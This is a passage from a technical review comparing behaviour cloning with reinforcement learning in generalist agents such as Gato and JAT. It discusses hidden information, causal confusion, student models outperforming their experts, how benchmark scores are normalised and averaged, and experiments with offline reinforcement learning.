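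The average can also leave out an action the student needs. Suppose an agent looking for a prize can peek into a box for a small fee. The expert already knows where the prize is, so it never peeks, and a student that copies it never peeks either. But peeking would be well worth the fee for the student, which could learn to do it through reinforcement learning on its own observations. *Look Before You LEAP* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. The teacher sees a close-up of the relevant detail, so it rarely declines to answer. A student that sees only the full image learns to answer just as readily, even when it cannot see enough to determine the answer.

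Hidden information does less harm when the student can work it out from what it has seen. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on three simulated walking and running tasks. The experts saw the full physical state, such as the body's exact velocity, while the students saw only the last few camera images. In theory, imitation is competitive if the body responds predictably to commands, because recent images then reveal most of the state. Randomness in the body's movements can leave an error that no amount of imitation removes. In the experiments, imitation became less competitive as motor noise increased. Students could also do better by copying an expert trained with extra motor noise than by copying one trained for the actual task.

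Self-delusion, the problem that Ortega and colleagues analysed, adds a further error to this gap. Suppose the student guesses the left box. If it treats its guess as though the expert had made it, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize left | chose left) = (1 · ½) / (1 · ½ + 0 · ½) = 1

An expert who knows where the prize is chooses left with probability 1 if the prize is on the left and 0 if it is on the right. These probabilities describe an informed expert, so the correct calculation for a student that guessed leaves them out, and the probability that the prize is on the left stays at ½.

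In a longer task, the mistake can override evidence from the world. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time, and the others pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the student tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The probability that machine 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. If the student counts its own choice as the expert's, the probability rises to 33%, because an expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best one.

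The simulation results were consistent with this calculation. Of three students that treated their own actions as evidence, two settled on the wrong machine. One of them played a bad machine in 19 of 20 rounds, though it paid out only five times. Three students that learned only from the results of their actions tried more machines early on, and all ended up mainly playing the best one.

A demonstration in the prompt helps because the expert chose its actions, which makes them real evidence of which machine is best. If the prompt shows the expert playing machine 1 twice on the same set of machines, the probability that machine 1 is the best is already 90%, before counting any winnings. The student may still mistake its own later actions for evidence, but it starts with a nearly correct belief about which machine is best.

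DAgger-style training can also remove self-delusion, provided that the expert has access to the hidden fact when it labels the student's situations. The student then learns from examples in which its own earlier actions are not evidence about that fact. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger was designed for a different purpose, to prevent compounding errors. A student that predicted its expert perfectly would have little need of DAgger for that purpose, but the bias from hidden facts remains however large the network and the dataset are. The paper also shows that recordings alone cannot generally remove this bias without some assumption about what is hidden. Return conditioning, as in Decision Transformer, has a related flaw. The model treats a request for a high return as evidence that conditions are favourable, even though the request is the user's choice.

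These results suggest a test. If a student performs worse than the expert because it lacks information, giving it that information should close the gap, while more recordings of the same kind should make little difference.

### Copying the wrong cue

A student can learn the wrong behavior even when its input contains everything it needs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network may learn to brake when the light is on. On the road it then fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until it brakes. A network that cannot see the dashboard drives better because it has to base its braking on the pedestrian.

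Causal confusion occurs when the student model relies on something that accompanies the expert's action in the recordings but does not cause it. The sign is that extra information improves the student's predictions but worsens its behaviour. de Haan and colleagues produced this effect in several standard tasks by adding the previous action to the input. In Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. On Pong, the student given the number predicted the expert's moves in new recordings better than a student without it, but scored lower when it played.

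They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the game GTA V. A network that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. When it drove, it covered only 54% of the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions, though collision counts varied widely.

History often causes this problem because actions tend to repeat. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a student that has learned to repeat the previous action a copycat. If an expert changes its action on only one step in 50, a copycat is right 98% of the time but misses every change, and the changes may be all that matter. Gato could learn to do this because its input includes its own earlier actions. On the real robot it saw no history, so the most obvious shortcut, repeating the previous action, was unavailable.

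To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs. They then tried different subsets in the environment and kept those that led to high returns. On MountainCar (a car that must climb a hill) and Hopper (a one-legged robot), this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. But the method requires acting in the environment and observing returns, which a student that learns only from recordings cannot do.

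Researchers disagree about how to classify these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work attributed them to a mismatch between the expert's situations and the student's, rather than to causal confusion. The paper describes the problem as unsolved, since most remedies address one misleading cue and have not been shown to work for another. Querying the expert, as in DAgger, is more general but resource-intensive. The paper's recent examples of the problem include generalist robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction.

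For Gato and its successors, a low prediction error is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour. Experimenters can remove or scramble a suspicious cue, such as the previous action, and see whether the score goes up.

### How a student can beat its expert

A student that reproduces its data exactly can do no better than the best expert in the data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove this in *Transcendence* (2024) for the case where every expert is equally likely to have supplied the action in any given situation. The student's action probabilities are then the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

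The student can do better than the expert if it samples at a low temperature, which shifts probability towards the actions it already considers most likely. Suppose an expert picks the best of five moves 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A student that has learned these probabilities finds the best move 60% of the time if it samples from them, and every time if it always takes the most likely move. This works because the expert's mistakes are spread over several moves, so no single mistake is as likely as the best move.

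This also works with several experts who are good at different things. Suppose one expert always finds the best of four moves in openings and guesses in endgames, while another does the reverse. If openings and endgames are equally common, each expert is right 62.5% of the time. In either kind of position, the average of the two experts' move probabilities is 62.5% for the best move and 12.5% for each of the others. A student that samples from this average is no better than either expert, but one that takes the most likely move is always right. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

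One test of the idea used transformers trained to predict the moves in human chess games. Each model was trained only on games by players rated below a cut-off. At a temperature close to zero, the models with cut-offs of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where a low temperature avoided a serious blunder.

A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not varied enough, and they found less variety of moves in the common positions they could measure. This fits the theory, because a vote removes only mistakes that the voters do not share. If most players fall for the same trap, the most likely move is the one that falls into it. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human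 expert could not.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this error removal "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform the sources of its data. In skill selection, the model draws on the right expert for each input, and in skill generalisation it goes beyond what any single expert knew.

Gato's recordings probably meet the condition for denoising in part, since agents that are still learning take some actions at random. Its scores should therefore rise at lower temperatures where the experts' mistakes were random, and stay the same where the experts all made the same mistake. Hidden information complicates this prediction, because an expert who knows something the student doesn't can seem to act at random. Suppose only the expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize, and the prize is in the left box 60% of the time. The recordings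 then show the expert opening the left box 60% of the time. A student that takes the most likely action always opens the left box, so it misses the prize in the 40% of episodes when the expert knew to open the right one.

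## Benchmark scores: how close the students came to their experts

Gato came close to its experts in some domains and fell far short of them in others. Reed and colleagues ran the trained model 50 times on each simulated control task and averaged the returns. They did not use prediction error because it had not tracked return well on tasks held out of training. Their main result, reported in May 2022, was that Gato scored above 50% of expert level on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

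### Gato's scores by domain

The same paper gives an average expert-normalised score for twelve domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Gato's average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 46 | 93.2% |
| DM Lab | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | 45 | 87.0% |
| Manipulation Playground | 4 | 83.8% |
| Sokoban | 1 | 68.0% |
| DM Control Suite from state features | 30 | 63.6% |
| Modular RL | 38 | 62.9% |
| Procgen | 16 | 60.8% |
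| RGB stacking, simulated | 1 | 58.0% |
| Atari, extended set (random difficulty and game mode) | 28 | 57.8% |
| Atari, standard set | 51 | 30.9% |
| DM Control Suite from pixels | 28 | 26.3% |

The twelve figures average 65.3%, but this gives the single Sokoban task as much weight as the 254 DM Lab levels. With every task weighted equally, the average is 75.8%, or 62.0% if DM Lab is excluded. The list leaves out 54 control tasks, which come from the Playroom, the real stacking robot and the two randomised versions of the Control Suite.

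Gato's scores could vary widely within a domain. On the 30 Control Suite tasks with state features, it scored above 80% on 18 but no higher than 50% on nine. The average across all 30 was 63.6%, so those nine must have averaged about 35% or less. Scores on BabyAI were more even, with only three levels below 80%: GoToImpUnlock (59%), Unlock (74%) and BossLevel (75%). BossLevel is the hardest level, and two earlier models trained on it alone, with a million demonstrations, had scored 77% and 90%.

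The Meta-World figures are barely consistent. Reed and colleagues count 35 of the 45 tasks above 80% but only three above 90%. For the average to be 87.0%, almost every task would have to score very near the top of its range (below 80%, 80–90%, or above 90%), so one of these numbers may be a misprint.

For the real robot, the comparison is with a policy that Lee and colleagues had trained for the stacking task alone, also by cloning successful episodes. On sets of shapes that were missing from the training data, Gato did about as well as this specialist. For example, its success rate was 24.5% against the specialist's 23% on one set, and 66.5% against 66% on another. Training the same network on hundreds of other tasks seems to have reduced Gato's stacking performance little or not at all.

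### What the count of 604 tasks includes

The headline is one point on what statisticians call a performance profile. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this as the share of N normalised scores x that reach a threshold τ:

P(τ) = (1/N) · Σ 1[xᵢ ≥ τ]

The term in brackets is 1 if the score reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Reed and colleagues plot the number of tasks that reach the threshold as τ varies, but the figure people quote is for τ = 50%, which is a lenient threshold for a model trained to copy the expert.

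The total of 604 is also slightly too high because it includes the eight text and image datasets, which have no expert to compare with. The 450 tasks are about 76% of the 596 control tasks.

DM Lab matters more. Gato averaged 91.4% across its 254 levels, so it must have cleared the threshold on most of them. If it did so on all of them, DM Lab accounts for 56% of the 450 successes, and Gato succeeded on about 196 of the other 342 control tasks, or 57%.

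Experts are also unusually easy to imitate in DM Lab. Most of its levels are hand-built, and according to Reed and colleagues, each of these keeps almost the same map in every episode, mainly changing details such as wall colour or lighting. Gato therefore saw nearly the same places when it played these levels as in the recordings. A score of 100% was also easier to reach on these levels, because the expert had not trained on them.

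Gato's poor scores on Atari and on control from pixels are harder to explain. Images can't be the whole reason, because Gato did better on DM Lab, which also uses images. The amount of data probably contributed. Gato had about 1,240 recorded episodes per standard Atari game, compared with about 65,000 per DM Lab level and 100,000 per BabyAI level, and in the theory of cloning, the student's shortfall depends on the number of episodes. But Gato reached 87.0% on Meta-World with only about 2,100 episodes per task, and it scored much higher on the extended Atari set than on the standard set, despite having fewer episodes per game there.

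Part of the difference comes from how the tasks are scored. A BabyAI episode is worth at most about one point, so any student that completes the instruction reasonably quickly scores close to the expert. In many Atari games, a player keeps scoring for as long as it survives, so an expert that rarely dies can score many times more than a competent player. Gato's low average of 30.9% on the standard games partly reflects how strong the experts were, since Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of those games and scored at least twice the human average on 11.

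### A larger network or fewer domains

To see whether Gato was too small for its tasks, Reed and colleagues compared it with versions of 79 million and 364 million parameters. They averaged the normalised scores within each domain and then across domains. After the same number of training tokens, the larger models scored clearly higher. This would be expected if the smaller networks could not represent the policies of all their experts, but a larger network may also learn faster from the same data.

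Gato's developers also trained two agents on a single domain each. The first was the same size as Gato, with 1.18 billion parameters, and was trained only on the 51 standard Atari games. It beat the average human on 44 of them, compared with 23 for Gato. It fell short only on the seven games where the experts it imitated were also below human level.

Reed and colleagues read this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better. That may be right, but the Atari agent had two advantages. It used its whole network for Atari, and it trained only on Atari, while the standard Atari games made up 9.5% of Gato's training. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether Gato did worse because it lacked capacity or because it had too little training on Atari. It also doesn't show how close the Atari agent came to its experts, because the paper gives no expert-normalised score for it. An agent can beat the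 average human on 44 games and still be far behind experts that score many times higher than the human.

The second agent had 79 million parameters and learned all 50 Meta-World tasks from single-task MPO experts. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts, averaged over 500 runs per task, without the simulator's internal physics state, which Gato received. Success is a yes-or-no measure, so 96.6% isn't directly comparable with Gato's 87.0% of expert return. But a network one-fifteenth the size of Gato could evidently learn 50 manipulation tasks when trained on nothing else.

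### JAT's scores and two ways to average them

JAT, the open model from 2024, is less than a sixth of Gato's size and took about nine days to train on eight graphics processors. Gallouédec and colleagues trained it on 157 control tasks in four domains, along with some text and images. The fourth domain, MuJoCo, is a set of 11 simulated bodies and mechanisms, such as a walking humanoid and a pole balanced on a cart. All the experts except the BabyAI bot learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The Atari experts trained for 2 billion steps per game, ten times as long as Gato's.

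JAT's headline figure, 65.8% of expert level, is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended this measure for results like these in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). A few very high scores can dominate a plain mean, while the median does not change even if nearly half of the tasks score zero.

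Take eight invented scores: 0, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 90 and 100. Their mean is 31.3 and their median 12.5. The interquartile mean uses only 10, 10, 15 and 20, and comes to 13.8. JAT's Atari results look much like this:

| Domain | Tasks | Interquartile mean | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 39 | 99.0% | 86.2% |
| MuJoCo | 11 | 84.8% | 73.6% |
| Meta-World | 50 | 65.5% | 62.8% |
| Atari | 57 | 14.1% | 31.1% |

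The headline score of 65.8% is the average of the four interquartile means. On Atari, the interquartile mean is less than half the plain mean, because JAT was close to its expert in a few games, such as Boxing (92%) and Krull (93%), but close to random play in many others. It scored under 10% in 25 of the 55 games with a usable score and above 50% in only 12. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) also uses the interquartile mean because such skew is common on Atari.

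JAT's plain mean of 31.1% is doubtful, because the paper's own list of scores for individual games averages about 25%. The difference matters because Gallouédec and colleagues use the 31.1% to place JAT just ahead of Gato's 30.9%. They warn that such comparisons need great caution, since the two models had different experts and the JAT team had to estimate the random scores. Human scores are a more neutral standard, and they put Gato somewhat ahead. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 games, while JAT beat the average human in 21 of 57.

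In MuJoCo, the interquartile mean overstates how close JAT came to its experts. The model reached 102% on Swimmer, 100% on Pusher and 99% on Reacher, but only 10% on Humanoid, 24% on Inverted Pendulum and 35% on Humanoid Standup. With 100 test episodes on each of the 11 tasks, the lowest quarter of the results is 275 episodes. The three failed tasks account for 300 episodes, so the interquartile mean excludes most of their results. Similarly, JAT's 99.0% in BabyAI doesn't reflect its scores of 2% on a level that requires moving two objects and 53% on BossLevel.

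Some of the failures fit the theory of compounding errors, since a humanoid that loses its balance falls over and a pole that tips too far cannot recover, while a swimmer cannot fall. But Walker2d can fall too, and JAT reached 95% on it. *Vintix* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about the cause. To get MuJoCo experts for their own generalist agent, the team cloned JAT's published recordings. Their Humanoid clone averaged 7,528 points, compared with 6,281 for the recorded expert and only 713 for JAT. On Inverted Pendulum, the clone averaged 1,000, the recorded expert 475 and JAT 117.

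The recordings therefore contained enough for behaviour cloning to learn both tasks. JAT's shortfall must come from something else about the model, most likely that it had to learn so many other tasks with a small network and limited training. The clones also scored higher than the experts they copied, perhaps because cloning removed some of the experts' random errors.

JAT's smaller experiments also suggest that sharing one model among many tasks lowered its scores. The best model in the six-task test of observation prediction reached 99.1%. The full JAT model also predicts observations, but on the same six tasks its scores average 84%. The comparison is loose because the 99.1% may be an interquartile mean. Still, adding 151 other control tasks seems to have lowered scores about three times as much as predicting observations raised them.

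### Tasks that JAT may have confused

On Meta-World, where all 50 tasks use the same arm, JAT has to work out the task from its observations and the latest reward. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that it fails some tasks because it mistakes them for others, possibly including basketball, where it scored 0%.

The scores of similar tasks support this suspicion:

| JAT did well | Score | JAT did badly | Score |
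|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep into | 99% | Sweep | 1% |
| Handle press | 84% | Handle press side | 1% |
| Plate slide back side | 96% | Plate slide back | 24% |
| Push | 94% | Push wall | 21% |

Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the results for the tasks on the right, since JAT would then have had more trouble with the closely related tasks on the left. On plate slide back, JAT's returns had a standard deviation of just 1.7 points around an average of 197, compared with 87 around 718 for the expert. JAT was apparently doing almost the same wrong thing every time, as it might if it had misidentified the task.

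Gallouédec and colleagues nevertheless concluded from their ten-task experiment that confusion is a minor problem. But they chose the ten tasks at random from 50, so the chance that both members of a given pair were included was (10 · 9)/(50 · 49), or 3.7%. The experiment was therefore a poor test of confusion between look-alikes, because it probably left out most of the pairs that cause confusion.

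The same experiment gives only weak support for JAT's remedy. The model that received rewards as input had a 51.8% chance of beating the model without them on a randomly selected task (the "probability of improvement"). The authors call this effect small but significant, but with their margin of 2.5 percentage points either way, the range includes 50%, which would mean no effect. A reward can reveal the task only after the arm has done something that different tasks reward differently, and by then a wrong movement may be well under way.

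### What a normalised score hides

A normalised score depends on the expert as much as on the student. In the Atari game Asterix, JAT's expert averaged about 3,700 points, while the older R2D2 agent had scored 999,153. JAT scored 800, which is 17% of the way from random play to its own expert's score but only 0.06% of the way to R2D2's. Even a perfect copy of JAT's expert would get 0.35% of the way from random play to R2D2's score. Of JAT's 57 Atari experts, 14 were below human level.

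JAT's best Atari result was on Pitfall, where it scored 98%. Random play loses 229 points, the expert loses 1.4 and JAT loses 6.7. JAT scored high because it learned to avoid losing points, which was all its expert could do. The expert scored zero on Venture, the same as random play, and scored less than random play on Bowling, so neither game has a meaningful normalised score.

A student's score can also fall because it is compared with a better expert. Polubarov and colleagues retrained seven of JAT's published Meta-World experts because they performed poorly or too erratically. On push back, the old expert earned 85 points and the new one 396. JAT earned 82, so its score would fall from 97% to about 21% against the new expert. On disassemble, the old expert earned 42.8 points and random play 40.3. JAT's score of 17% is a percentage of that 2.5-point gap, and its standard deviation was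 391 percentage points. The retrained expert earned 527 points, which would lower JAT's score to about zero.

Vintix used stronger experts than JAT, which lowers its normalised scores, so ranking the two models by those scores understates Vintix. Agarwal and colleagues describe a related problem on Procgen, where researchers often divide each score by that of a PPO agent, and a few games with very large ratios dominate the mean. They recommend a scale that runs between estimates of the lowest and highest possible scores, so that results don't depend on how well another agent played.

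Gallouédec and colleagues caution that a score of 100% may be unattainable in BabyAI because the expert bot had information the student lacked. But the bot's advantage is smaller than they suggest if it works as Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues describe. Gato averaged 93.2% and JAT 86.2%, so a large handicap on most levels is unlikely, though missing information could still explain much of the gap on a few. This can now be tested with *Minari* (2026), a collection of reinforcement learning datasets that includes bot recordings for every BabyAI level in two versions, one with the agent's partial view and one with the full grid. If a student does much better with the full grid, hidden information was holding it back.

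On the Manipulation Playground, Gato had better information about the scene than its expert, so missing information cannot explain why it reached only 83.8%.

Finally, these scores come from very few trained models. Gato's results and JAT's main results each come from one trained network. Testing a network 50 or 100 times on a task averages out luck within the episodes, but it doesn't measure how differently a second network trained the same way would have scored. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that it took roughly 50 to 100 training runs to estimate a median score precisely. Reed and colleagues report no statistically significant differences between the Gato models they compared on parts of the benchmark. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 93% on BabyAI and 31% on Atari, but the difference between 30.9% and 31.1%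 is too small to be meaningful.

Students have come closer to their experts since then. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores near expert level on most of its 209 training tasks, which span ten domains, including robot arms, driving and the control of heating and cooling in buildings. The ten domains do not include Atari, where Gato and JAT fell far short.

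## Experiments that set copying against reinforcement learning

Gato and JAT had different experts, tasks, networks and training budgets, so their scores cannot show how much performance either agent lost by copying actions and ignoring rewards. A fairer test keeps the data or the tasks roughly fixed and changes the training objective. Several teams have run such tests since 2022, and much of the apparent disagreement between their results comes from differences in the quality of the recorded data and in whether the agent could collect more.

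### When rewards should help

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the theoretical guarantees of the two methods. Its offline method estimates returns from the recordings and subtracts a penalty for actions that the recordings seldom contain, an approach called pessimism. Pessimism matters because a value learner's target uses the highest estimate among all available actions. If the network overestimates an action that nobody took, the maximum selects that action, and a student that cannot try it has no way to correct the error.

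Data quality enters the theory through a number C*. If C* is 1, the recordings come from the best possible policy. If it is 2, everything that policy would do appears in the recordings at least half as often as in its own play. When an episode's return is at most 1, the student's shortfall from the best policy is at most about

cloning: (C* − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N

offline reinforcement learning: √(C* · S · H/N) + C* · S · H/N

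Here H is roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, S is the number of distinct situations and N is the number of recorded steps. Constants and logarithmic factors are left out.

More recordings shrink every term except the first term in the cloning bound. With C* = 1.01 and H = 100, that term is 0.5, so the bound allows a clone to lose half of the largest possible return however much data it has. With C* = 1, the term disappears, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can improve on S · H/N in the worst case. Offline reinforcement learning can still outperform cloning on nearly perfect data if the task has helpful structure, for example if only a few situations require the expert's exact action.

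These bounds assume that a student learns nothing about one situation from another. They therefore suggest where to look for an advantage, but experiments have to measure its size in neural networks.

### Asking for a high return

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at about the same time as Gato, trained one transformer with 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. The data were unfiltered recordings of DQN agents throughout their training, from unskilled to competent play, with two runs and 100 million steps per game.

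A model that simply imitates such data learns to play like a mixture of beginners and experts. Lee and colleagues avoided this with return conditioning. Each timestep in their sequences contains the screen, the return still to come, the action and the reward. During training, this return is taken from the recording. The model learns to predict which returns are likely from the current position, and which actions go with each return.

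At test time nobody knows the future return, so the model needs a target. In the original Decision Transformer, the user picked one. Lee and colleagues instead sample a target at every step, after tilting the model's own predictions towards high values:

log P(R | expert, history) = log P(R | history) + κ · (R − R_low)/(R_high − R_low) + constant

"Multi-Game Decision Transformers" sets κ to 10, R_low to −20 and R_high to 100. Each reward counts only as −1, 0 or 1, so the return R is closer to a count of scoring events than to a game score.

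Suppose the model assigns a 90% probability to a remaining return of 10 and a 10% probability to a return of 70. The bonus is 2.5 for the first and 7.5 for the second. The difference of 5 multiplies the odds of the higher return by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability from 10% to 94%. A return to which the model assigns almost no probability stays unlikely. The model then samples an action based on the chosen return and repeats the procedure at the next step.

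This is still imitation, but selective. The model copies what players did when things went well, even if they were just lucky. It never estimates what would happen if it took a different action.

The model's interquartile mean score was 126%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human 100%. The interquartile mean for its training recordings was 101%. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance in training, since the scores of five smaller models trained with different random seeds had a standard deviation of only 5 points. But the model was tested under easier conditions than the DQN agents had played in. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (2022), a follow-up on the same recordings, explains that the recorded games replaced the agent's chosen action with its previous one on 25% of steps. Lee and colleagues turned this off for their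 tests, so some of the improvement over the data may come from more reliable controls.

Comparisons between students avoid this problem. The cleanest one compares the return-conditioned model with a clone, which is the same transformer without the returns. In the published list of scores, the return-conditioned model has the higher average in 35 of 41 games, although the paper gives the number as 31 in its text. It scored 14,706 on Asterix against the clone's 5,163, and 5,174 on Seaquest against 1,176.

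Lee and colleagues also trained a value network online, letting it play all 41 games for about 4 billion steps, roughly as many as the recordings contain. The transformer beat it in 28 games. Across 40 of the games, the transformer's median score was 78% of human level, compared with 68% for the online network. Specialists trained on one game each scored higher than every generalist.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that adds pessimism to DQN-style value learning, had the worst results and did not improve with larger networks. But both value learners used convolutional networks, so they differed from the transformer in architecture as well as objective. When Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of convolutional network with return conditioning, it did worse than the transformer but better than CQL. The architecture explained some of the gap, and the objective seemed to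 explain the rest.

For a test closer to Gato's training method, the team kept only the best 10% of episodes from each game and retrained models with 40 million parameters. Filtering improved the clone, but the return-conditioned model did better when trained on all the episodes, and that version also beat the clone trained on the best ones. Filtering therefore makes sense for a model that has no way to distinguish good play from bad, but it discards data that a model with return labels can use. The return-conditioned model may have done worse on the filtered data as much because there was far less of it as because it was less varied.

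Finally, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their models on five held-out games: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. They used 1% of each game's recordings, about 500,000 steps. The return-conditioned transformer did best, and every pretrained network beat a CQL network trained from scratch. But the team did not train a transformer from scratch on the same 1%, so this experiment cannot separate the benefit of the 41 earlier games from the benefit of the method.

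### Learning values from poor recordings

Return conditioning has a weakness that value learning can avoid. Suppose one recording shows a player who walks from an entrance to a door and then wanders off, earning nothing. In a second recording, another player starts elsewhere, reaches the same door, goes through it and earns 10 points. The training data show only a return of 0 from the entrance, so a return-conditioned model has no successful example to copy there. Q-learning uses the second recording to assign the door a value of 10 points, then passes that value back, slightly discounted, to the step in the first recording that leads from the entrance to the door. Researchers call combining parts of different recordings in this way stitching.

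The 2022 follow-up tested this idea on 40 of the Atari games with a method it calls Scaled Q-learning, which builds on CQL. For a recorded action a in situation s, the loss is

L = α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] + error in predicting the return

The sum runs over all available actions a′. The bracketed term lowers high estimates in general and raises the estimate for the recorded action, which makes the student less likely to choose actions missing from its training data.

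Scaled Q-learning used a larger, more modern convolutional network with a separate output layer for each game. It also predicted a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number. Predicting a distribution raised the median score of the largest network from 59.5% to 98.9%, possibly because errors in a single number depend on each game's reward scale. Removing pessimism had an even larger effect, lowering the interquartile mean from 114.1% to 13.5%. CQL's failure in the earlier experiment was therefore largely due to the particular implementation used.

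The team used two sets of recordings, one from only the first fifth of each DQN agent's training and the other from the whole of it:

| Recordings | Human-normalised score of the recordings | Return-conditioned transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| All of training | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |

With the better recordings, the two methods were nearly equal by this measure, and the 2.3-point difference is well within the variation between training runs. The median favoured Scaled Q-learning more clearly, by 98.9% to 78.2%. With the poor recordings, the transformer scored below the play in its training data, while Scaled Q-learning scored well above it, even though the Scaled Q-learning model had 80 million parameters to the transformer's 200 million. The poor set was also only a fifth of the size, so both methods had less data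 as well as worse data.

The team also trained a clone with the same network as Scaled Q-learning. On the poor recordings, Scaled Q-learning scored higher in 31 of 40 games, including Demon Attack (14,230 against the clone's 766) and Enduro (2,298 against 639). However, it scored lower on a few games, such as Hero and Time Pilot.

Atari has a small menu of buttons, which makes it easy to compare the values of all available actions. Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, studied continuous control, on 132 tasks of which 30 used real robots. Their model, Perceiver-Actor-Critic (PAC), has about a billion parameters and contains both a policy and a critic, the part that estimates returns. For one recorded step, the loss is roughly

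L = −(1 − α) · mean of [w(a′) · log π(a′ | s)] − α · log π(a | s) + β · critic's error

Here a is the recorded action, and the mean is taken over ten other actions a′ sampled from a slightly older copy of the policy. The weight w(a′) grows with exp(Q(s, a′)/η), so actions with higher estimated returns get more weight, and η controls how much more. The setting α ranges from 1, where the policy is a clone, to 0, where it learns only from the critic. PAC normally uses α = 0.75, so the policy remains mostly a clone, and the cloning term stops it from drifting towards actions that the critic overrates.

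The team could therefore change the objective while keeping the architecture. They tested two clones. One learned only from successful episodes. The other learned from everything and also trained a critic, which its policy never consulted. The Control Suite figures below are percentages of expert return, and the others are success rates:

| Tasks | Success rate in the data | Clone of successful episodes | Clone with unused critic | PAC | PAC, α tuned per dataset |
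|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite (32 tasks) | not stated | 75.8% | 84.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| Building towers (7) | 75% | 64.0% | 71.3% | 69.3% | 69.6% |
| Building pyramids (30) | 75% | 64.0% | 62.4% | 63.5% | 64.9% |
| Inserting gears (3) | 97% | 81.0% | 79.7% | 80.3% | 89.3% |
| Stacking, in simulation (1) | 28% | 17.0% | 11.0% | 55.0% | 52.0% |

On towers and pyramids, where the data were fairly good, reinforcement learning made almost no difference. On the stacking task, it roughly doubled the data's success rate, while both clones fell below the data's rate. The gap was larger on five real-robot stacking tasks, where the clone succeeded 7.1% of the time and the tuned version of PAC succeeded 69.8% of the time. Rewards can still help when the recordings are good. On gear insertion, an exception to the pattern, 97% of the recordings succeeded, yet the tuned version beat the clones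 by more than 8 percentage points.

Much of Gato's shortfall on the Control Suite did not come from copying itself. Gato reached 63.6% of expert return there, while a clone that Springenberg and colleagues trained on a large amount of Gato's Control Suite data reached 84.6%. Their clone had a newer architecture, fewer domains to learn, and a short text label naming each task.

### New levels of familiar games

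In the experiments so far, the students played the games or tasks in their recordings. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested students on new levels. For each of the 16 Procgen games, they recorded play on 200 levels and tested the students on 100 others. They compared cloning with two transformer methods, one of them return-conditioned, and three offline reinforcement learning methods, including CQL.

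With expert recordings, cloning did best on both the training levels and new ones. It still did best when the team mixed in an equal amount of play from an agent half as good as the expert, although evidence from Atari and robotics suggested that this would help the methods that use rewards. All the methods did worse than an agent that had learned by playing the training levels itself.

As a check, the team trained and tested the same methods on a single level. With mixed recordings, offline reinforcement learning then equalled or beat cloning on most games, as in earlier research. Cloning did better only when the methods had to learn many levels at once.

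The evidence that cloning generalises better is weaker than the ranking suggests. With the mixed data, every method's performance fell by about the same amount between the training levels and the new ones, so cloning won on the new levels mainly because it had learned the training levels better. The mixed data were also fairly good, averaging about three quarters of the expert's return, and no one has shown that cloning would keep its lead with data as poor as those on which Scaled Q-learning did best. Recording more levels helped every offline method, but adding more recordings of the same levels did not.

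The problem extends beyond Procgen. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* starts by observing that offline reinforcement learning often does worse than imitation, although in principle it should do as well or better even with much worse data.

Pessimism may hurt generalization, because a student that assigns low values to unfamiliar actions may perform badly on unfamiliar levels. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than its pattern. They studied a simulated two-jointed arm that reaches for a central point. Its shoulder is at one of four places around a circle during training and can be anywhere on the circle during testing. The best movement is the same in every case apart from the rotation, so the estimated values should be the same too.

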